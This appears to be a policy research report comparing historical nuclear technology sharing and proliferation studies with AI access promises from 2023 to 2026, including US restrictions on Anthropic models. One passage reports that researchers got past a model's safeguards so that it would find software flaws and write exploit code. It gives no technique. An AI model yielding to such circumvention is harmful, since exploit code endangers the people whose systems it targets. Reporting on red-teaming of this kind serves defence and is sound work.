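Rivals have been more willing to share methods that make weapons harder to steal or to set off without permission. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with coded locks, which stop anyone without the code from arming the weapon. In December 1962 the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly because he hoped Moscow would copy them. Washington gave up almost nothing by doing this, because a Soviet bomb that a rogue officer could not fire made Americans safer whatever Soviet leaders intended.

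American help went much further after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and left nuclear weapons in four new countries. Under a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the United States helped to move warheads from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to Russia, supplied secure containers and rail cars, and paid to dismantle missiles and submarines. By 2013 the programme had, by its own count, helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. Scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories also worked together to protect stocks of plutonium and uranium. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and stopped most of the remaining security work at the end of 2014.

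Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that both technology and politics explain why Washington shared nuclear safety and security methods in some cases and withheld them in others. A government can share a simple device by explaining the idea, as McNaughton did. More complex systems depend on know-how that specialists can pass on only by working together, and each side then risks revealing how its warheads work. American and Russian laboratories built enough trust in the 1990s to manage that risk. When China sought help with locks that decade, Washington declined, and contacts between the two countries' laboratories collapsed in 1999 amid accusations of Chinese spying.

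A 1993 agreement created something like Eisenhower's pool. Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations. By the time the sales ended in 2013, Russia had supplied ten thousand times as much as the Soviet Union pledged in 1956. But the arms race had already ended and Russia badly needed the money, so the sales were a result of the race ending, not a cause. The coded locks did not slow the race either, as Soviet warhead numbers rose for more than twenty years after McNaughton's speech.

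### Could any offer have overcome the distrust?

Each offer that Moscow turned down would have left the Soviet Union behind, at least until the final stage. The United States kept building or developing the weapons in question during the talks. Moscow could also compare each offer with how Washington handled smaller requests. In 1986 Gorbachev cited the American refusal to share machine tools. In 1946 Stalin could have cited Britain, which had helped to build the bomb but lost access to American industrial know-how under the Atomic Energy Act, seven weeks after Baruch's speech.

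Defenders of these offers can argue that better terms would have made no difference, because the two sides distrusted each other too much. For 1946 the evidence mostly supports them. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. American politics made agreement nearly as unlikely. According to a 2009 Times Higher Education review of *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that news of Soviet atomic spying made any scheme that relied on trusting Moscow "political suicide" for Truman. They also argue that neither state could accept even a 1 per cent chance of the other cheating.

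Zaidi and Dafoe likewise conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning several causes would each have been enough. They think only very different circumstances could have changed the result, such as two equally strong powers or, as one historian has speculated, Stalin's death in 1945. Summerscales reports, however, that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report before Baruch changed it. Given Stalin's orders, they probably would still have lost interest if required to open their plants.

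The reply is much weaker for 1986. Four months after Reykjavik, Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition of a deal on medium-range missiles. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty under which the two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and he accepted American inspectors, which Stalin had refused. Gorbachev could agree to this without believing in shared missile defences, because each side gave up weapons that the other could count and neither had to wait years for the other to deliver a technology.

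Earlier agreements had worked in much the same way. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, traces the treaties of 1963 to 1972 to fears that both superpowers shared, including a nuclear-armed West Germany and the spread of the bomb to newly independent countries. One 1972 treaty dealt with the problem that Reagan later tried to solve by sharing. Both governments agreed not to build nationwide missile defences, and each could check the other by satellite. The treaties set limits, which none of the sharing offers achieved, but they did not end the race. Cameron notes that Washington kept modernising its weapons to reassure allies and domestic critics, and that the competition in technology continued through the 1970s and 1980s.

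Distrust also does little to explain why the warning centre stalled. The two militaries had just shared a control room for three weeks, and the project was then held up by disputes over tax and liability. Neither government seems to have wanted the centre enough to settle such ordinary disputes.

So distrust did not rule out every agreement, but it did prevent those in which the weaker side had to wait for the stronger one to deliver. A leading state might have reduced the problem by delivering something smaller first. In January 1987, three months after Reykjavik, the United States lifted its special controls on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union. It did nothing similar with missile defence, so nobody knows whether a series of small deliveries would have made Reagan's offer easier to believe.

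## Did receiving nuclear technology make states more or less likely to seek weapons?

Offers between rivals were too few to analyse statistically, but since the 1950s leading states have shared reactors, fuel and training with dozens of countries that had no nuclear weapons. Those countries should have started weapons programmes less often than similar countries that received less help if sharing leads to restraint, and more often if it makes a bomb cheaper and more tempting, as Fuhrmann argues. Political scientists have tested both predictions statistically and reached different conclusions.

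### What such a study compares

Only the nuclear record allows this kind of test. Governments sign agreements for most nuclear cooperation, so researchers can count them. A bomb programme is a large and separate effort, so historians can usually say roughly when one began. The record also covers some 150 countries over half a century. In biotechnology, any list of weapons programmes would be partly guesswork, because the Soviet Union hid its programme behind a civilian drug agency. In space, few countries have received rocket technology. In semiconductors, a country that buys advanced chips takes no later step as distinct as starting a bomb programme.

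In the usual design, each row of data covers one country in one year, such as Brazil in 1970. It shows whether the country had the kind of help under study and whether it began a weapons programme. Researchers often check instead whether a programme began in the following year, so that they don't mistake help attracted by a new programme for its cause. They drop a country from the data while its programme runs and add it back if it gives the programme up.

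Comparing states that received nuclear technology with those that did not would mislead, because rich industrial countries are more likely to own reactors and also more able to build bombs. Researchers therefore control for factors such as income, heavy industry, hostile neighbours, recent military disputes, alliances with a nuclear power and type of government. They then estimate how much the help changes the odds of seeking weapons among countries that are alike in these respects. Too many controls can also mislead. If reactors lead to bombs by producing trained engineers, a model that compares only countries with equal numbers of engineers will hide that effect.

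The main difficulty is that countries rarely start weapons programmes. The data Miller analysed contain 6,198 country-years between 1954 and 2000 but, judging by the published rates, only 15 starts, so reclassifying one or two of them can change a result.

### Studies that found danger

Fuhrmann used the broadest measure of help, the agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation that countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found a link between these agreements and weapons programmes, and concluded that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist. In the later book *Atomic Assistance*, he separated the agreements by type and found that those on nuclear power were also linked to a higher chance of seeking weapons. This method counts signed agreements, whether or not the supplier delivered anything.

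Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, used a much narrower definition of help and studied whether countries got a bomb, not whether they started seeking one. He counted only "sensitive" assistance, meaning bomb-grade material in quantity, help with designing a weapon, or help with enrichment or reprocessing plants. Twelve countries received such assistance. Nine countries got a bomb between 1945 and 2000, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance.

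In Kroenig's main model, sensitive nuclear help raised a country's risk of acquiring the bomb by 711 per cent, to about eight times that of a similar country without it. Among the 18 countries that already had a weapons programme, the increase was 338 per cent. When Kroenig paired each country-year that followed sensitive help with the most similar one that did not, the estimate rose above 1,200 per cent. These estimates are large but imprecise. Given its standard error, the first is compatible with anything from about twice the risk to 28 times.

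In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, trained its scientists and passed on a weapon design. Israel assembled its first bomb by 1967. Such help can save a recipient years of trial and error, and the recipient may finish before other governments can organise pressure. American intelligence learned what Israel was doing too late to do much about it.

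Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) examined the IAEA's technical cooperation projects since 1972. It found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with spent fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. Most of the agency's projects are in other fields, so the finding applies to only a small part of its work. Miller lists the paper among several studies that link nuclear assistance to proliferation.

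### Studies that did not

Kroenig reports in footnotes that removing China, Israel or Pakistan alone from the data did not change the main finding, but removing any two of them made it statistically insignificant. Kroenig also found, again in a footnote, that countries with foreign help to build a research or power reactor appeared less likely to get the bomb, and this result was statistically significant in some versions of the model. Kroenig suggested that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain might be working, with countries giving up the option of a bomb in return for help with basic research and energy. This is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's claim that even research reactors are dangerous, and Kroenig was one of four scholars who published replies to that claim in *Correspondence* (2010).

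Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler (2010), in *Nuclear Assistance Does Not Cause Nuclear Proliferation*, reran Kroenig's analysis with a broader control, a standard index of national power that combines measures such as population, industry and military strength. With this control, sensitive nuclear help had little effect on whether a country got the bomb. Perhaps strong states attract help and could also build a bomb without it. This explanation is plausible for China, which finished the Lanzhou enrichment plant after the Soviet experts had left, but much less plausible for Israel.

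Other researchers found no increased risk of proliferation from civilian nuclear help, and some results suggest a lower risk. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, reports that Philipp Bleek's models supported neither Kroenig nor Fuhrmann, and that in some of them countries that received more civilian help were significantly less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe the help itself was the cause and suspected a missing variable. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result and was more willing to believe it.

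Hymans offers a reason to believe it. A weapons programme needs talented people to spend years on secret work that much of the world condemns, and foreign cooperation gives those people other choices. Scientists who have trained abroad can emigrate. Those who stay have contacts and reputations of their own, so they can more easily argue with the government. Most writers on proliferation instead assume that the recipient gains whatever the supplier provides.

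Hymans uses Yugoslavia as a test case. Under Josip Broz Tito, it received generous nuclear help from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe when controls were minimal, so if such help leads to bombs, it should have done so there. Hymans argues that the scientists' foreign ties instead made them more likely to protest or leave, and that the nuclear programme collapsed sooner than it otherwise would have. Yugoslavia is only one country, and Hymans accepts that cooperation brought some other states closer to a bomb. But the case shows that even in theory, it is an open question whether such help makes a bomb more or less likely.

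### What Miller found about power reactors

Miller asked a narrower question, whether countries that produce nuclear electricity are more likely to seek weapons. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had a power reactor working or under construction and never pursued a bomb. Several of them, including Finland, Japan and both German states, faced serious threats. Another 17 countries pursued weapons after 1954. Ten of these had an energy programme at some point during that pursuit, but only five had started the energy programme first, and only Argentina had a working power reactor when it began pursuing weapons. Scholars still disagree about whether Argentina wanted a bomb.

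The next table gives Miller's yearly rates. The number of programmes is worked out from the rates.

| | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working power reactor | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No working power reactor | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Reactor working or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| No reactor working or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

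Countries with nuclear power appear slightly less likely than others to seek weapons if only working reactors count, but more than twice as likely if reactors under construction count too. Three weapons programmes account for the entire change. One was probably Iran's, and Miller doubts its classification because Iran had suspended work on its Bushehr reactor when it began its weapons programme during the war with Iraq. A gap as large as the one in the lower half of the table would arise by chance about one time in ten.

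When Miller then added controls, an energy programme was associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons in seven of nine models, but the effect was not clearly different from zero in any of the nine. Among the models with economic controls, the highest estimate was that countries with an energy programme had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. By comparison, reaching a certain level of heavy industry multiplied the odds by about seven.

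Miller acknowledges that these tests are weak. The 592 country-years in the first row of the table should have produced about 1.5 new weapons programmes if a working reactor made no difference, and about three if reactors doubled the risk. They produced one. Miller's figures therefore rule out a very large danger from power reactors, but they cannot distinguish a modest danger from a modest benefit.

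The same problem arises in asking whether energy programmes help states to finish a bomb. By Miller's coding, four of the nine countries that sought weapons with an energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. North Korea is in the second group because the reactors under the Agreed Framework were never finished. Moving it to the first group would change the success rates from 44 and 38 per cent to 50 and 29 per cent.

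Miller has better evidence on how energy programmes might restrain a government. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries' weapons programmes, the agencies underestimated progress 51.5 per cent of the time when the country had no energy programme and 14.8 per cent when it had one. This does not mean they were more accurate about countries with energy programmes, whose progress they overestimated far more often (48.1 against 15.2 per cent). Reactors seem to have made Washington more suspicious and more willing to impose sanctions. Weapons-seeking countries with energy programmes faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of years, compared with 8.9 per cent for the others.

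### How the results can fit together

Much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counts as help. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Among them are Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all of which sought weapons by Miller's coding. If such a country signed its agreement before it sought a bomb, it supports Fuhrmann's argument that help makes states more likely to seek weapons. Miller's tables record the same country as seeking a bomb without an energy programme, which counts against a link. Both codings are reasonable, but Fuhrmann is testing the effect of agreements while Miller is testing the effect of energy programmes.

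The definition of assistance also affects how India's bomb is counted. Kroenig does not treat the research reactor behind it as sensitive help, so India appears in Kroenig's data as a country that built a bomb without such help. But Fuhrmann uses India as a case study of how peaceful assistance spreads weapons.

It is harder to tell whether the help or the ambition came first. Ten of Kroenig's twelve recipients of sensitive help, all except Japan and Algeria, are also on Miller's list of countries that sought weapons at some point. Governments that want a bomb look for enrichment and reprocessing plants, and some suppliers knew the plants were for weapons. China gave Pakistan a weapon design, and the Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb. The three successes in Kroenig's data are therefore cases of a state helping a friend to arm, and they provide little evidence about what happens when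 a supplier offers civilian technology to a country that has not decided to build weapons.

Ordinary reactors raise the same problem. Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for building weapons, and France chose a reactor design that would also produce plutonium well suited to weapons. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after starting their weapons programmes. Miller measures the outcome in the following year, which accounts for governments that sign for a reactor just after starting a bomb programme, but not for those that sign because they hope to start one five years later. Suppliers also prefer customers with enemies, which makes it even harder to separate the effect of their help from that of a state's existing ambition to build weapons.

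Sensitive help probably makes a state that already wants a bomb more likely to succeed. This fits Kroenig's cases and the history of Israel and Pakistan, although the statistics alone would not prove it. Ordinary civilian help probably has a small effect compared with those of industry and security threats. Studies disagree on whether it encourages or discourages the spread of weapons, and neither claim has strong statistical support.

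### The treaty as a whole

After 1970, suppliers offered civilian nuclear technology as part of a treaty that also brought inspections, so comparing members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with other states might be a fairer test of the bargain. *Has the nuclear nonproliferation treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons?* (Bressler, 2021) starts from President John F. Kennedy's fear in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them in 1963, and only five more have acquired them since. No country has produced nuclear weapons while it was a treaty member under inspection, although North Korea tested one three years after leaving.

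Optimists argue that the treaty discourages states from seeking weapons because its inspections make cheating easier to detect and because nuclear power operators, who would lose business if their government cheated, have reason to oppose cheating. Pessimists reply that states join because they already do not want the bomb, so the treaty only separates them from states that want weapons and changes nobody's plans.

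*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes research on the Non-Proliferation Treaty by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They reviewed 13 earlier studies, of which six found that members were less likely to seek or get weapons and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), they tried to address the pessimists' objection that countries with little interest in weapons are more likely to join. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its characteristics, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. The estimated chance of pursuing weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

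This nearly sixfold difference is the best statistical evidence that the bargain as a whole worked. The rates are much higher than Miller's, but the two sets are not comparable. The samples differ, and a measure of pursuit may count every year that a programme runs, while Miller's tables count only its start.

The pairing works only if the model accounts for what governments wanted, and governments hide this. Two countries may have the same income, neighbours and alliances, but one has quietly decided against a bomb and joins the treaty because it gives up nothing by doing so, while the other wants to keep the option and stays out. They look identical in the data, so comparing them would wrongly attribute the first country's restraint to the treaty. CSIS adds that some governments join sincerely but are replaced by leaders who regret it, and no record shows which members are sincere.

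Fuhrmann and Lupu accept that they cannot measure every relevant difference, but they calculate that a hidden factor would need quite a large effect to reverse their result. A government's private wish for a bomb might well have an effect that large, since it is the most direct cause of a weapons programme. The case for the treaty therefore depends more on what inspectors and intelligence agencies have caught, and on how other governments responded, than on the sixfold difference.

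### Could anyone isolate the promise of technology?

None of these studies separates the promise of technology from inspections, alliances and outside pressure. Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Miller measure technology that countries received or signed agreements to receive. The treaty study measures membership, which combines all of these. None measures whether suppliers kept their promises, so the studies cannot show whether countries with reliable suppliers were less likely to seek weapons than countries with unreliable ones.

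A cleaner test would compare countries with the same inspections and the same allies but different offers of technology. Suppliers have made such countries hard to find. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the inspection rule that the United States had set in 1978, and after that countries could rarely buy nuclear technology without accepting inspections. Many customers were also American allies. Bressler cites a model by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman in which the two superpowers worked together to keep their own allies from getting nuclear weapons. If the model is right, reactors and fuel may not have mattered much.

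Archival research comes closer to answering this question than the regressions do. Miller writes that Sweden had planned to make plutonium for weapons as a by-product of its energy programme. But its reactors used American heavy water, and using that water for military purposes would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States. By 1963 Swedish officials had also concluded that a different type of reactor, fuelled by enriched uranium from the United States, made more financial sense. Buying that fuel meant accepting American inspections, and the United States kept the price low partly to steer countries towards reactors that were less useful for weapons. The cheap, dependable supply of American fuel was one of several reasons Sweden gave up its plans for a bomb.

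In Taiwan the pressure was more open. Most officials at a 1977 meeting said that Taiwan had to accept American demands about its nuclear programme, because reactors would soon supply half its electricity and Washington controlled the fuel. The United States made a similar threat to South Korea, and Canada warned that it would block the sale of power reactors unless Seoul gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Taiwan and South Korea both ended their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. Washington had also threatened to withdraw its military protection, so even here the fuel threat doesn't fully explain the outcome. Miller calls both easy cases for the argument, since the two governments depended on the United States for much more than uranium.

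They also show that a supplier's leverage depends on what it already delivers. Taiwan gave way because it was counting on American fuel, and a government that expected the fuel to stop anyway would have had less to lose by refusing. The leverage is also worth little if the supplier will not use it. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when other foreign policy aims took priority, and both countries went on to build nuclear arsenals.

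## Promises to share AI, 2023 to 2026, and how they have fared

Most promises to share AI are less than four years old, and few included an amount or a date. American companies own the strongest models, so they made the most specific promises of access, but the US government could decide whether they kept those promises. Apart from chip licences, the government itself has made almost no promises specific enough to be broken.

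### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House then opposed adding 70 more, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well.

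Anthropic expanded the project anyway. At the end of May it told the European Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). CPO Magazine reported that Anthropic confirmed on 2 June that it was adding 150 organisations, including ENISA, in about 15 countries.

On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been promised access, unlike ordinary foreign customers. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

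The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders can repeat the comparison. If it holds, barring foreigners from Fable 5 protected very little.

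The security case for restricting Mythos 5 is much stronger. It is the same model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic says it finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A government has good reason to want few people using it. But Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5 to partners it had vetted, and the order excluded even the foreign partners in that group.

The US government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, and the model returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with its testers, and computing power. Mythos 5 went first to approved American organisations.

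ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency may use it only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The order caused only part of the delay, because the two sides also spent months arguing over the terms. Anthropic's promise counts as cut back.

### What the G7 talks produced

The G7 summit at Évian began three days after the order. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed exempting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, and that several delegates raised the idea with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. European officials wanted to study what Mythos could do to their banks, none of which had access to it. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen,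 argued that both Europe and America gain if Europeans can safely use the best models, because the two use each other's technology and have linked financial systems.

G7 leaders promised closer cooperation on AI's risks and opportunities in a joint statement, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). It's hard to say what would break that promise, so it cannot be scored.

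Washington was already using the term "trusted partner" in its own policy. An executive order of 2 June asked developers to give the US government up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Later that month the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American company before a launch.

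The restrictions were also uneven, so for a few weeks an ally's access depended on which American company it dealt with. Anthropic could not serve any foreigner, while OpenAI widened its cybersecurity partnerships in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and other allied countries. Axios could not establish why (*White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, 2026). The EU had already secured OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, according to DigitalToday.

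Some of the president's supporters disliked the restrictions too. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, warned that they departed from Trump's strategy of winning the AI race by favouring innovation: "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that limiting a finished model just before release does not slow work on the next one.

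### Britain's early access

In June 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government early or priority access to their models for safety research. Later that year Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute, and by late 2024 the institute was testing American models before release. In April 2026 the institute tested Mythos Preview and found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

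On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, though comparable American organisations did get it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Anthropic did not explain why. British officials feared that American companies were falling into line with the American government. These fears looked justified later that month, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them.

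The administration argued that the United States should test the systems first because their developers were American companies. Trump had also said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that the companies did not object. It also reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, but the model came out weeks before the request became public. Either the White House asked earlier than the press knew, or Anthropic first decided to withhold the model on its own.

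Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of testers could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. But the security case against sharing is weaker here than for Mythos. Britain's AI testing institute looks for dangers in models that Americans will also use, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, says it has more capacity than its American counterpart. In 1962 the United States told even the Soviet Union about its coded locks for nuclear weapons, because safer Soviet weapons also protected Americans.

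In October the administration dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. American companies may now share new models with the institute again, but they don't have to. The 2023 promise counts as cut back, because the institute received most major models but not all. The score is debatable, since the promise of "priority access" didn't specify which models it covered.

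### American exports and Pax Silica

The United States also wants other countries to buy its AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an export programme in which groups of American companies offer complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications. The government can support the sales with loans and guarantees. One stated purpose is to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

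The programme offers to sell but guarantees no country an amount, so it fails the counting rule. The June order also exposed a weakness in it, because a country that had bought the whole American package would have lost its strongest Anthropic models that evening and would have had no promise to appeal to.

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Its early members included Japan, South Korea and Israel. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed in San Francisco to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

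The San Francisco Declaration resembles the CoCom export bans more than Eisenhower's offer to share reactors. The partners agreed to protect technology together, but nothing reported about the declaration obliges any of them to share it. Members may still hope that belonging to the group will make Washington more willing to license chips and models to them.

### China's offers

China made its offers just as US allies were worrying about American ones. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that on the last day of the Évian summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a new AI organisation. A month later, 29 countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Public accounts describe its work as promoting cooperation and governance but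 do not mention any technology that members will receive, so the agreement cannot be scored.

President Xi Jinping's promises were more specific. ABC News' *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) reports that China will offer developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years and give 30 countries access to a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Xi also said that no single country should dominate AI and that governments should not define national security too broadly, a criticism of American restrictions.

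Both promises should be easy to keep. Shared equally among about 130 developing countries, the 5,000 places would come to fewer than 40 each over the five years. An "opportunity" could mean anything from a week's seminar to a degree, so sceptics and the Chinese government may count them very differently, as happened with China's two billion vaccine doses. The weather system is more like GPS, because China can add users cheaply without teaching them how to build it. Neither promise can be judged until more of the five years has passed and outsiders can see which countries have the system.

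Recipients praised the offers. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, said that China's initiatives had helped developing countries build their abilities in AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders champion AI development for good purposes, shared benefits* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media and chose which remarks to report, but it also quoted Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, who was more cautious and said that emerging economies should contribute to AI and not merely consume what others make. Neither of Xi's promises would do much to help them contribute, although training might help a little.

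### Sharing that nobody can recall

China's most important form of sharing may be its companies' release of model weights, which its government never promised. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run, and companies such as DeepSeek have published them for many of their models. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights, adapt the model and keep using it, and neither the developer nor Beijing can switch off those copies. ABC News describes Chinese open models as attractive across the developing world, where they are often cheaper than American ones.

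An open model therefore removes much of the commitment problem, because users do not have to trust the company to keep supplying a model already on their own computers. But they can still run short of chips, and they do not receive the data or the methods that produced the model. In this respect an open model is like a "black box" enrichment plant that the owner may copy without limit but cannot redesign from scratch.

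The same feature makes open models more dangerous. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could add a filter because every user reached the model through its servers. A developer cannot add a filter to downloaded copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Governments therefore have a good reason to prefer hosted models for the most dangerous abilities. That reason is weaker when a freely available foreign model can already do the same things, as Anthropic found with the flaws in the Amazon report.

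The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as the White House was tightening its control over who gets American models, and K3 matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Sacks called this "concerning" and warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules if those rules slowed American companies down.

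Nothing obliges Chinese companies to keep publishing their models. In 2025 Alibaba released smaller Qwen models but kept its largest ones private and sold access to them. A country that builds its public services on open models can keep using today's version for as long as it has the computers to run it, but it may have to pay for the next one.

### Money for computing power and training

Poorer countries often lack the chips, electricity and engineers to use even a free model, so summits have produced funding pledges. At Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and others announced £80 million for AI projects, mainly in Africa. In September 2024 the US State Department and eight American technology companies announced more than $100 million for computing power, training and local data in developing countries. At the Paris summit in February 2025, France, several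 foundations and companies launched Current AI, which funds AI in the public interest. It launched with $400 million in pledges towards a target of $2.5 billion over five years.

The United Nations has asked for more money to help countries build their abilities in AI than it has been promised. In 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which opened the way for a fund for this purpose with voluntary contributions. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's yearly revenue.

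These pledges are much easier to add up than the payments donors have made, and without a record of payments, no one can judge whether the AI pledges have been kept. Some of the support takes the form of cloud credits, which companies can value at their own prices, and some may come from aid budgets that already existed. COVAX had to queue behind richer buyers partly because donors were slow to pay what they had pledged, and an AI fund with the same delays would face similar queues for chips.

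### How the conditions compare

Some conditions on AI access resemble those placed on other strategic technologies. ENISA's promise to use Mythos 5 only for defence narrowly limits its use, much like the "peaceful use" clause on early research reactors. The US government's 30 days of early access favours the home country, as did the rule that sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China must not delay American orders.

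The closest equivalents to inspection in AI apply to suppliers as well as customers. Developers give American officials models to test before release, and customers of Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to look for misuse. Foreign governments take no part in the American tests, so the results cannot reassure them the way IAEA inspections reassure a country's neighbours.

The order of June 2026 went further than any condition in the nuclear record, because it sorted people by nationality. A foreign user could not regain access by accepting inspectors or signing a pledge. The trusted-partner scheme is milder, but it resembles the condition of political alignment in that only Washington judges who qualifies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about the scheme, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that a classified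 threshold determines which models the executive order covers. The grounds for cutting off nuclear supplies, by contrast, are published in American law. In September, groups on the left and right asked the administration to publish its AI security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

None of these offers depended on a country stopping its own AI work, which is the kind of condition with the poorest record. Recipients therefore risk less if the promises fail, but the offers could not have secured restraint even if all had been kept.

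| Promise | Main conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to Britain, 2023: early or priority access to models | Safety research; US review first, added in September 2026 and dropped in October | Cut back |
| Anthropic to ENISA, June 2026: access to Mythos | Defensive use; US approval | Cut back |
| China to developing countries, July 2026: 5,000 training places over five years | None stated | Untested |
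| China to 30 countries, July 2026: access to an AI weather-warning system | None stated | Untested |

Including the two Chinese promises would raise the count from 43 to 45 and the number untested from eight to ten. The share of tested promises that were kept would stay at 37 per cent. The other two promises came from companies, and the count mainly covers promises by states. Including the company promises would lower the share to 35 per cent.

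## What the record implies for AI benefit-sharing proposals

No promise to share AI has so far required a country to stop its own AI work, but several proposals would. Others aim only to spread wealth or skills. A promise too weak to persuade a rival to stop its work may still help a poor country a lot, so each proposal should be judged by its own aim.

### What the proposals would share

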